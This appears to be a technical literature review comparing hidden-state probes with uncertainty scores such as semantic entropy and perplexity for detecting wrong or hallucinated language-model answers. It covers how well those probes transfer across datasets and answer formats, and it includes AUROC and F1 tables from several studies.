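New wording lowered the AUROC by 0.095 on average, and clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. The average drop was a similar 0.079 when Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the questions. However, the main result uses the best layer for each style, chosen on the test questions. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the average drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

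Training on a mixture of all four styles raised the AUROC on the three other styles by 0.061 on average and lowered it on textbook questions by at most 0.03. A simpler probe, similar to Cho and colleagues' two-average detector, also had a higher AUROC on clinical notes than logistic regression, by 0.070 on average. Logistic regression probably fit details of the textbook style too closely.

Because the rewritten questions may be more uniform than real ones, Mishra and colleagues also tested the textbook probe on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen and 0.680 for Llama, but only 0.606 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.542 for Gemma-2-2B. These questions also differ from MedQA in content, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

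#### Comparison with uncertainty scores

Averaged over the four styles, the probe's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.31 higher than that of token entropy and 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of self-consistency. It was only 0.05 higher than that of P(True) on Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 higher on Gemma-3-4B, and the two were within 0.01 of each other on Qwen and tied on Llama. New wording lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.095 and that of P(True) by 0.063. The probe's layer was chosen on the test questions, which gave the probe an advantage.

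Token entropy may have performed poorly because of the yes-no prompt. Entropy is low for both a confident "Yes" and a confident "No", so unlike P(True), it does not indicate which verdict the model gave. Entropy could do better when a model writes its own answers.

Mishra and colleagues also found that, for one model, the best cut-off for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. The probe's scores were poorly calibrated, with a mean calibration error of 0.341. Fitting a logistic curve to some of the marked test answers reduced the error to 0.135.

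### New topics and new exams

To test the probe on new topics, Mishra and colleagues sorted 351 of the questions into 15 medical specialties. In each of five splits, they trained the probe on seven specialties and tested it on the other eight. The AUROC was on average only 0.031 lower than on new questions from the training specialties. However, it varied widely between specialties, from 0.710 for rheumatology to 0.859 for nephrology when the results for all models and styles were combined.

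Changing the exam sometimes had a larger effect than changing the wording. The AUROC of the probe trained on MedQA fell by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where it was between 0.52 and 0.60. On the medical questions in MMLU, it fell by only 0.12, which is less than the largest estimated drop from new wording.

Some of the loss on MedMCQA could occur because its wrong answers are hard for any probe to detect. A probe trained on MedMCQA also did poorly on MedQA, with an AUROC of only 0.607, but that loss comes mainly from the transfer, since probes trained on MedQA averaged 0.775 there.

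The format of the questions does not seem to be the cause. MedQA questions usually describe a patient, so Mishra and colleagues had Claude rewrite 100 MedMCQA questions in that form, keeping the same answer choices. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. They suggest that the wrong answers in the two exams differ systematically, perhaps because the exam writers used different methods to make them plausible. They reached this explanation by ruling out others and did not test it directly.

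Retraining a probe on a small set of labeled answers from the new dataset might be easier than finding one that works on every dataset. Cho and colleagues' probes needed only about 100 labels to do well on supplied answers.

### Ten datasets, every pair

Orgad and colleagues tested much larger changes. For each of four models, they trained probes on each of the ten datasets in their main comparison and tested them on the other nine. The pairs include similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions, and unrelated ones, such as film reviews and arithmetic.

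The probes from all the other datasets used the layer and token position that worked best on the test dataset. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, because finding that layer and position requires answers from the test dataset that are already marked right or wrong. Someone who had those answers could also train a new probe on them.

#### Folding the AUROC

Orgad and colleagues did not report the ordinary AUROC for these tests. They used

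$$\max(\text{AUROC},\ 1 - \text{AUROC})$$

so that a probe would also get credit if the direction it had learned was reversed on the new dataset. A probe with an AUROC of 0.24 counts as 0.76. This is a reasonable way to find out whether two datasets share a direction in the hidden states. As a measure of error detection it is too generous, because the probe with an AUROC of 0.24 would flag mostly right answers. A developer would need marked answers from the new dataset to discover that its scores should be reversed.

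This measure cannot fall below 0.5. Most results were above 0.5, which Orgad and colleagues at first treat as a sign of some transfer. But even probes with no consistent relation to correctness would produce values above 0.5. For example, if the ordinary AUROCs of such probes were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the average after folding would be 0.55.

#### Subtracting the logit score

It is more useful to subtract an uncertainty score's AUROC from the probe's AUROC on the same test dataset. Orgad and colleagues chose the lowest logit within the exact answer, which needs no training and was their strongest logit-based score overall. The next table gives this score's AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct and the lead over it of a probe trained on the test dataset. A probe trained on another dataset still beats the score only if its AUROC falls by less than this lead.

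| Test dataset | Lowest logit | Lead of a probe trained there |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Movies | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA with documents | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions with documents | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Winogrande | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| MNLI | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Winobias | 0.53 | 0.39 |

After the subtraction, the transferred probes rarely had a lead. The exceptions mostly involved transfer between datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which require the model to recall facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI, which Orgad and colleagues group as common-sense reasoning.

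The two groups differ in how strongly they support probes. On TriviaQA, a probe needs an AUROC above 0.75 to beat the lowest logit, so a lead there means the probe detects errors fairly well. On Winogrande, the lowest logit is no better than chance, so a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would lead by 0.07 but hardly be useful.

Similar skills do not explain every result. Probes transferred differently from TriviaQA to arithmetic than in the opposite direction, and Orgad and colleagues could not explain why. The other three models had broadly similar results but differed in the details.

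Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several "skill-specific" ways rather than one universal way. They also suggest that much of the apparent transfer came from information already available in the logits. The subtraction is only indirect evidence for this suggestion, because a transferred probe that does no better than the lowest logit could still have a conditional gain, which they did not measure.

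### Answers based on supplied text

A year earlier, in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) found similar limits for hallucinations, here meaning content that a supplied text does not support. They had Llama-2-13B do three tasks: summarize news articles, continue a conversation using a given fact, and describe a restaurant from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and a word counted if at least two of them marked it.

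Their probe used a weighted average of the hidden states over the response, with weights learned in training, and combined the results from all layers. They measured its performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. About 70% of the conversation responses contained one, so a detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.82. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore included a detector that flagged responses at random, at a rate tuned for each task. They also tested the average log-probability of the tokens, which ranks responses in the same way as perplexity. The table compares these with probes from other tasks:

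| Detector | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Probe from news summaries | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Probe from conversation | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Probe from restaurants | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Probe from the two other tasks | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

All the probes in the table had the same amount of training data. Probes trained on the test task beat the log-probability by 0.06 to 0.14. Apart from the one result of 0.06, probes trained on other tasks were between 0.01 below the log-probability and 0.04 above it. This pattern matches Orgad and colleagues' results, although the tasks and the measure are different.

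The F1 of 0.06 for restaurant descriptions may be partly due to the threshold. About 54% of the descriptions contained a hallucination, so even random flags would have a precision near 0.54. With that precision, an F1 of 0.06 means the probe flagged only about 3% of the hallucinations. Nearly all of its scores on the descriptions were probably below the threshold from the news summaries. F1 doesn't measure whether the probe still ranked the descriptions correctly.

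#### Artificial errors

CH-Wang and colleagues found that the source of the errors also matters. They created a second set of hallucinations by editing reference texts or the information supplied with them. Such errors are easier to collect than a model's own, and a probe detected them very well when it had also been their training target, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.99. On the model's own hallucinations, the probes trained on artificial ones did worse than those trained on real ones:

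| Task | Trained on real hallucinations | Trained on artificial ones |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The two training sets were the same size for conversation and restaurants, but the artificial set was smaller for news summaries, which may explain some of the difference there. In the restaurant task, the probe trained on artificial errors did only about as well as random flagging, even though the type of text had not changed. Artificial errors therefore have the same drawback as the supplied answers in Cho and colleagues' tests.

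CH-Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor transfer between tasks. The probes may have learned features specific to each dataset, in which case training on many tasks could help. Or the hidden states may contain no consistent signal of hallucination. Probes trained on mixtures of two tasks barely improved on those trained on the better single task, but two tasks are too few to rule out the first explanation.

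### Detectors close to chance

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and other texts that a model wrote from supplied information, and tested them on SQuAD. All the detectors used the internal signals of Llama-2-7B. One, ReDeEP, combines attention to the supplied text with a measure of how much the model relies on knowledge stored in its weights. Another uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a small number of active features.

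| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Differences between RAGTruth's three tasks inflate the figures for that dataset, which makes the drop look larger than it is. Within each task, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69. On SQuAD this fell to about 0.51, so the probe lost nearly all of its ability to detect errors.

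Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. Logistic regression averaged 0.52 on the new tasks and 0.58 on the task it was trained on, so this test could show only a small loss. SAPLMA had the highest score on a new task, 0.65, when trained on summaries and tested on texts written from structured data. But SAPLMA trained on the structured-data task itself scored only 0.53 there. With results this inconsistent, the 0.65 may be due to chance.

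ReDeEP's results show that a detector without fitted probe weights can still depend on a dataset through its tuned settings. For Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with the settings from RAGTruth.

These comparisons are strong evidence that the detectors failed to transfer. They include only detectors that use internal signals, so they do not show whether a simpler score, such as perplexity or semantic entropy, would have done better on the same SQuAD answers.

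### Removing the direction of the question

*When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) introduces QAOD, a method that aims to make probes transfer better to new datasets. The paper argues that a hidden state at the end of an answer still contains much information about the question, and that this part of the hidden state changes most between datasets. QAOD removes that part before applying the probe.

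Let $h_Q$ be the hidden state at the last token of the question and $h_A$ the hidden state at the last token of the answer, both from the same layer. QAOD subtracts the part of $h_A$ that lies along $h_Q$:

$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

If each hidden state had only two numbers, $h_Q$ could be (3, 4) and $h_A$ could be (4, 2). Their dot product is 20 and the squared length of $h_Q$ is 25, so the part of $h_A$ to remove is 0.8 × (3, 4) = (2.4, 3.2). The remainder, (1.6, −1.2), is at right angles to $h_Q$. In a real model, this removes one direction out of thousands, and the direction differs for each question.

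QAOD then selects several layers and, within them, the numbers that best separate right answers from wrong ones in the training data. It favours layers that differ from one another, because neighbouring layers contain much the same information. A small neural network makes the final prediction.

#### Transfer to biomedical questions

Yao and colleagues trained QAOD and three earlier probes on a mixture of TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, and tested them on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. Their transfer results compare only trained probes, but they also report several uncertainty scores on BioASQ. SINdex, the strongest of these on all four models, is similar to semantic entropy. It samples ten answers and groups them by the similarity of their vector representations. P(False) is the probability the model gives to its own answer being false. The table puts these results together:

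| Detector | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.613 | 0.601 |
| P(False) | 0.655 | 0.738 | 0.792 | 0.793 |
| SINdex | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.817 | 0.832 |
| SAPLMA, transferred | 0.592 | 0.568 | 0.553 | 0.636 |
| QAOD, transferred | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.775 |

The SAPLMA probe can lose its advantage over perplexity when it is trained on different datasets. When trained on BioASQ, it beats perplexity by 0.16 to 0.26. When trained on the other three datasets, it beats perplexity on two models and loses on two.

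QAOD transfers much better. Its AUROC is only about 0.02 lower than that of the same kind of probe trained on BioASQ. It beats perplexity by 0.13 to 0.22, and the best of the earlier probes by 0.11 to 0.19. But SINdex, which uses no labelled answers, beats the transferred QAOD probe on every model, by 0.01 to 0.04. P(False) also beats it on the two Qwen models, the largest in the test.

#### Where the improvement comes from

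Yao and colleagues tested several versions of the probe on the two Qwen models, with the same training datasets and the same way of selecting layers:

| Input to the probe | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden states | 0.661 | 0.724 |
| Question hidden states | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| Both, without subtraction | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| Answer with the question direction removed | 0.767 | 0.775 |

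The version of QAOD that uses ordinary answer hidden states beats SAPLMA by 0.11 on Qwen3-14B and 0.09 on Qwen3-30B. Removing the question direction adds another 0.11 on Qwen3-14B and 0.05 on Qwen3-30B. At least half of QAOD's lead over SAPLMA therefore comes from other parts of the design, such as the use of several layers.

Measurements of the hidden states support the explanation for this improvement. Yao and colleagues compared the average hidden state on the three training datasets with the average on BioASQ. The part along the question direction shifted most, and the remainder shifted least. Such a shift would affect only the threshold of a linear probe, but QAOD's neural network is not linear, so a shift can also change how it ranks answers.

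BioASQ differs from the training datasets mainly in topic, since all four consist of factual questions. Yao and colleagues did not test QAOD on arithmetic or longer texts, and their results come from a single training run for each model. This evidence does not show that QAOD would solve the problem Orgad and colleagues found with unrelated tasks.

A transferred QAOD probe takes less compute than SINdex. On Qwen3-14B, the probe took 0.013 seconds per question, about 2% of the 0.64 seconds needed to generate the answer, whereas SINdex needs ten more answers. A system that can't generate the extra answers could use the probe instead, with an AUROC 0.01 to 0.04 lower.

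## Is semantic entropy a better training target than correctness?

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy detects errors about as well as a correctness probe on the dataset it was trained on. It also transferred better to new datasets in the original experiments, but later studies give this result little support. Training it doesn't require answers marked right or wrong, but the probe learns to treat an error as safe if the model repeats it every time.

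Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes in 2024 to avoid both the repeated sampling that semantic entropy requires and the labelled answers that a correctness probe needs. A semantic entropy probe needs extra sampled answers only for its training questions, and its labels come from those answers.

### Training the probe

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues stored the model's hidden states while it gave its most likely answer. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and computed the discrete version of semantic entropy. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions, but the method doesn't use the reference answers, so any suitable questions would work. For short answers they used 2,000 training questions, which takes 20,000 samples that only need to be generated once.

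Logistic regression needs two classes, so they divided the questions into high and low semantic entropy. They chose the threshold $\gamma$ that makes the values within each group as similar as possible, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i:\,SE_i<\gamma}\left(SE_i-\mu_{\text{low}}\right)^2+\sum_{i:\,SE_i\geq\gamma}\left(SE_i-\mu_{\text{high}}\right)^2$$

where $\mu_{\text{low}}$ and $\mu_{\text{high}}$ are the means of the two groups. Suppose five questions have semantic entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 gives a total squared error of 0.67, while one between 0.9 and 1.6 gives 0.50, the lowest possible. The Connecticut question, with a semantic entropy of 0.90, would therefore count as low in this set. In a training set of easier questions it could count as high.

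The exact threshold made little difference. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well, and replacing the two classes with graded labels did not help in early tests.

Kossen and colleagues tested probes at the last token of the question and near the end of the answer. A probe at the end of the question takes less compute, because a system could use it to decline a question before writing anything. For their main comparisons, they used the end of the answer and joined the hidden states of five adjacent layers, which gives the probe 20,480 numbers per answer with Llama-2-7B.

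### Can hidden states predict semantic entropy?

The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95 for short answers, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when applied at the end of the question, so much of the information is available before the model answers.

Some of the highest values may reflect only the format of the questions. On BioASQ, probes for Llama-2-7B had very high AUROCs even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many yes-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy. A probe could do well just by recognising them. If 80% of the low-entropy questions and 20% of the high-entropy ones were yes-no questions, a probe that detected only this format would have an AUROC of 0.80.

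To check that the probe follows semantic entropy itself, they gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions with and without a passage that makes the answer easy to find. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered mean semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. An entropy of 1.84 corresponds to about six equally likely answers, and 0.50 to fewer than two. Without the passage, the probe's predicted probability of high entropy was mostly around 0.9. It fell when the passage was included, even though the probe had been trained on questions without passages.

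This result counts against the idea that the probe only recognises types of question, since the questions stayed the same. But the probe could have responded either to the higher chance of a right answer or to the presence of a relevant passage. An irrelevant passage would have been a useful control. The baseline accuracy is also puzzling, because Kossen and colleagues report 64.8% elsewhere for the same model's short answers on TriviaQA. The context test may have used a different prompt.

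### Detecting wrong answers

Neither target was clearly better on the dataset used for training. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probe to 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe, depending on the model and the length of its answers. The two probes had equal amounts of training data, but only the correctness probe used correctness labels.

The semantic entropy probe did better on new datasets. Kossen and colleagues describe this test in two ways. In the main text, they train on one dataset and test on the others. The caption of one figure has them training on all datasets except the test dataset. According to the appendix, the tables and bar charts use the first method. Each result for a test dataset is the average of three probes, each trained on one of the other datasets. The table gives the average lead over the correctness probe, with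 its standard error, and the layers each probe used:

| Model and answers | Entropy probe's layers | Correctness probe's layers | Lead of entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 28–32 | 12–16 | 0.105 ± 0.035 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 21–25 | 25–29 | 0.099 ± 0.029 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | 28–32 | 18–22 | 0.077 ± 0.013 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 76–80 | 75–79 | 0.079 ± 0.030 |
| Llama-2-70B, sentences | 74–78 | 76–80 | 0.022 ± 0.004 |
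| Llama-3-70B, sentences | 76–80 | 31–35 | 0.062 ± 0.019 |

The choice of layers could explain part of the lead, because Kossen and colleagues picked layers by performance on the training datasets, and the two probes often used different ones. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the lead was still 0.079 for Llama-2-70B's short answers, where the probes shared four of their five layers.

The standard errors come from only four test datasets. All four contain factual questions, so they differ from one another much less than trivia and arithmetic did in Orgad and colleagues' tests. The lead was also largest on BioASQ, and yes-no questions may again be part of the reason. A guess on such a question has an even chance of being right, so a probe that predicts low entropy for these questions may rank answers well without detecting uncertainty about the facts.

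Sampled semantic entropy, naive entropy and P(True) all did better than both probes on new datasets, but they require ten extra answers per question. The semantic entropy probe therefore approximates sampled semantic entropy with less compute, but has a lower AUROC.

### Two explanations for the better transfer

Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict than correctness because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and on a marking procedure that makes mistakes. For example, if a model is evenly divided between "New Haven" and "Hartford", small differences in probability decide which one it writes. Its answer could be marked correct or incorrect, but the semantic entropy is high in both cases. They found that probes for high or low semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than probes for correctness, which supports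 this explanation.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The threshold for semantic entropy was chosen to separate the two classes well, which makes the target easier to predict, and no one can make a similar choice for right and wrong answers. The results on yes-no questions also show that a probe trained on an easy target may not transfer.

Noise in the correctness labels may still have mattered. The labels for short answers depended on how many words the answer shared with the reference, while GPT-4 or GPT-4o marked the full-sentence answers. For Llama-2-70B, the semantic entropy probe led the correctness probe by 0.079 on short answers and by 0.022 on full sentences. Better labels for the correctness probe could explain the smaller lead, but the longer answers and the smaller training set could also have contributed.

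The other explanation is that a correctness probe learns features that predict errors only in its training dataset. If a model does badly on sports questions in one dataset, the probe may learn to flag sports questions, which is useless for medical questions. A semantic entropy probe might instead detect that the model has failed to recall the relevant facts, which could happen on any topic. However, a model that does badly on sports questions would probably also give varied answers to them, so a semantic entropy probe could learn the same shortcut. Kossen and colleagues leave open which explanation is right for later work to establish.

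### Later tests

Phillips and colleagues included a semantic entropy probe in their tests of selective answering, which used newer models. Both probes used the hidden state at the end of the question. The table gives the average AUROC over four models:

| Dataset | Sampled semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
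| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The correctness probe did better in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average lead of 0.034 over all 12. The semantic entropy probe did better in the other three, all on BioASQ, where yes-no questions could have helped it. The test sets were small, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. In every combination, sampled semantic entropy did better than the probe trained to predict it, by 0.07 on average.

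Phillips and colleagues tested each probe only on the dataset it was trained on, so their results don't contradict the claim about transfer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) did test transfer, and got the opposite result to Kossen and colleagues. It introduced CLAP, a correctness probe that uses a small transformer to combine the hidden states of all layers. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues compared CLAP with other probes on 20 pairs of training and test datasets, drawn from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of questions about cities, athletes and films.

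On average, CLAP's AUROC was 15% to 45% higher than that of semantic entropy probes, depending on the model. It ranged from 2% lower to 6% higher than that of simpler correctness probes trained on single layers. The simpler probes must therefore have beaten the semantic entropy probes too. The figures imply that a correctness probe on the last layer had an AUROC about 12% higher than the semantic entropy probe for Llama-3.1-8B and 38% higher for Llama-7B.

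Suresh and colleagues report only relative gains for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how well any of the probes worked. If CLAP's AUROC was below about 0.73, a 45% gain would mean that the semantic entropy probe did worse than chance. For two of the pairs, they report CLAP's AUROC with Llama-7B separately, and it was no higher than 0.57. They also used several datasets that repeat one type of question, and a single layer for the semantic entropy probe, whereas Kossen and colleagues joined five. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but semantic entropy probes do not seem to transfer better for all models and datasets.

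A third test is even less favourable to semantic entropy probes, but harder to interpret. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), an evaluation of 22 detectors, reports AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 for these probes on five of six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. On the sixth, HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, the AUROC was 0.67 in the main table, though the text gives a maximum of 0.62. The paper's own version, a small neural network trained to predict semantic entropy, scored 0.50 to 0.62. SAPLMA, a correctness probe, reached 0.91 on HaluBench.

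Four of the six datasets supply right and wrong answers instead of using the tested model's own. For the other two, Hussain and Kantarcioglu list a single count of right and wrong answers for all 12 models, so those answers may not be the tested model's own either. Semantic entropy measures how much one model's answers vary, so there is little reason to expect it to predict errors in answers from another source. A correctness probe, by contrast, can learn from any labelled text. The near-chance results are therefore weak evidence about how semantic entropy probes perform on a model's own answers.

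### What the probe inherits

Sampled semantic entropy is low when a model repeats the same mistake, and a probe trained on it inherits this weakness. If all ten samples for the Connecticut question were "New Haven", it would get the label "low", just like a question with ten correct samples. Even if the hidden states for the two questions differ in a way that reveals the error, training penalizes the probe for using that difference. A correctness probe is trained with different labels for the two questions, so it can learn to separate them.

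Phillips and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA fit this account. Many answers had a semantic entropy of zero whether they were right or wrong, and the semantic entropy probe had an AUROC of only 0.779, compared with 0.888 for the correctness probe. Cho and colleagues found that sampled semantic entropy did little better than chance on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so a probe trained to predict it would be unlikely to do much better there.

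This weakness could grow as models improve. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, found that larger models gave more consistent answers about familiar people and things, even when the repeated answer contained an invented detail. If repeated mistakes make up a larger share of a model's errors, a semantic entropy probe will miss more of that model's errors.

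Semantic entropy can also be high when all of a model's answers are right. A model asked to name any city in Connecticut could give ten different correct answers, and a probe trained on the resulting high-entropy label would learn to treat the question as risky. Suresh and colleagues raise the same objection to any detector that relies on agreement between samples.

The labels also contain sampling error. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that discrete semantic entropy tends to be too low at typical sample sizes. Ten samples can never give more than 2.30, the value for ten different meanings. For a probe with two classes, this error changes a label only when it moves a question to the wrong side of the threshold. Taking more samples would reduce the error but would not help with mistakes the model always repeats. It would be more practical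 here than for sampled semantic entropy, because only the training questions need the extra samples.

Probes trained on the two targets make different mistakes, so a system could use both. They can share one run of the model, so the second probe adds almost no computation. In Phillips and colleagues' tests, combining them gave a higher AUROC than the correctness probe alone in nine of 12 cases, but the average gain was only 0.012. The combination also requires correctness labels, so it loses the main practical advantage of training on semantic entropy.

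## How does the form of the answer change the comparison?

Linear probes outperform uncertainty scores most clearly on long factual answers. In the most detailed comparison, a probe's AUROC on these answers was 0.09 to 0.23 higher than that of token entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy. On short trivia answers, mathematical solutions and code, the probe's advantage varies by model and is sometimes absent. On long chains of reasoning, a classifier that only counts features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, comes within 0.04 of a probe.

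### Short answers and single letters

In a short answer such as "New Haven", one or two tokens determine whether the answer is right. Few other tokens can lower the average token probability, so perplexity mostly reflects uncertainty about the city. Sampling more answers takes little compute, and an entailment model can easily group them by meaning.

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so its wording can't vary. With four options, the entropy is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and sampling reveals nothing beyond the probabilities of the four letters. If a model gives B a probability of 0.6, about six in ten samples will be B. Self-consistency and semantic entropy therefore only approximate numbers that a single run of the model already provides.

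But those four probabilities may not show whether a model chose A because it recalls the fact or because it tends to pick the first option. A probe might be able to separate the two cases. In Li, Ma and Wang's cybersecurity tests, a classifier built from the letter probabilities and agreement between samples had almost the same AUROC as the probe for Qwen, whereas in open recall the identifiers themselves were the best signal.

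### Two kinds of uncertainty in long answers

In a long answer, the model also has to choose which facts to mention and how to phrase them. Suppose it is describing Hartford and has written "Among its best-known residents was". It gives "Mark" a probability of 0.4 and "Katharine" and "Harriet" 0.3 each, for Mark Twain, Katharine Hepburn and Harriet Beecher Stowe, who all lived in Hartford. The token entropy is 1.09 nats, which is higher than the 0.94 nats after "New" in the Connecticut example, although any of the three names would be correct.

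Semantic entropy has a related problem with long answers. Ten long answers to the same question rarely have the same meaning as a whole, because each may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compared biographies claim by claim.

A probe can score every token from hidden states that the model has already computed. It can also learn to ignore harmless variation, because its training set includes many true names that the model chose from several possibilities. However, training it requires labels for individual parts of an answer, since one biography may contain a correct birthplace and an invented award.

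### Labelling entities with web search

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) created such labels for entities, including names, dates, places, quantities and citations. CH-Wang and colleagues had earlier labelled individual words by whether a supplied document supported them, but Obeso and colleagues wanted to check answers against facts in general.

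They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual information. They then wrote about ten times as many new prompts on specialised topics, notable people, research that the model should cite, and landmark court cases. The prompts ended with an instruction to give as many specific details as possible. The models' answers were up to 2,048 tokens long and contained many entities.

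Claude 4 Sonnet extracted the entities from each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two labels as hallucinations. A real but obscure paper could therefore count as a hallucination if the search found no evidence of it.

The researchers checked the labels in two ways. A human annotator who also searched the web agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. They then inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

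These mistakes probably lower the AUROC of every detector. They could also favour a probe over an uncertainty score, because the same procedure produces the training and test labels. For example, if Claude tends to label obscure citations as wrong, the probe can learn to predict that label.

Entity labels also don't suit every factual error. A false sentence may connect a real senator with a real treaty, so neither entity is invented. In some such cases, Claude marked the whole phrase instead. The median marked passage was still only five tokens long.

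### Linear and LoRA probes

The linear probe uses the logistic formula from the first section. It takes the hidden state of each token from a layer 95% of the way through the model and gives the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

This rule is useful because an error may affect only one token. In "born in 2002", the final "02" could be the only wrong part. Training every token to score high would penalize the probe for giving "born" a low score. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

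$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\left(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probe's score for token $i$, $y_i$ is the token's label, $y_s$ is the label of entity $s$, and BCE is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Tokens inside entities have a weight $w_i$ of 10 and all others have a weight of 1, since most of the text is outside the entities. The value of $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and later only from the highest-scoring token in each entity. If the probe gives "02" a score of 0.9 and the three earlier tokens 0.1 each, the unweighted first loss is 2.30 for each of those three tokens, while the second loss is 0.11 for the whole entity.

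The other version, a LoRA probe, also alters the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W$ and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Obeso and colleagues put adapters in all the layers before the one the probe reads and trained them together with the probe.

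Unlike training a usual probe, training a LoRA probe changes the model's hidden states so that they predict errors better. Its results therefore do not show how much information the original hidden states contained. The changed weights can also alter what the model writes. A developer could avoid this by leaving the original model unchanged and running a modified copy over its answers, but this takes extra computation.

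### Results on four datasets

The main training set had about 25,000 answers from five models, most of them long and some from TriviaQA. Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on LongFact and TriviaQA, and on two datasets that were not in the training data. HealthBench contains medical questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems. Each cell gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, followed by Llama-3.3-70B:

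| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 / 0.706 | 0.651 / 0.645 | 0.902 / 0.812 | 0.714 / 0.780 |
| Token entropy | 0.742 / 0.712 | 0.665 / 0.647 | 0.938 / 0.842 | 0.782 / 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 / 0.714 | 0.654 / 0.604 | 0.910 / 0.810 | 0.852 / 0.793 |
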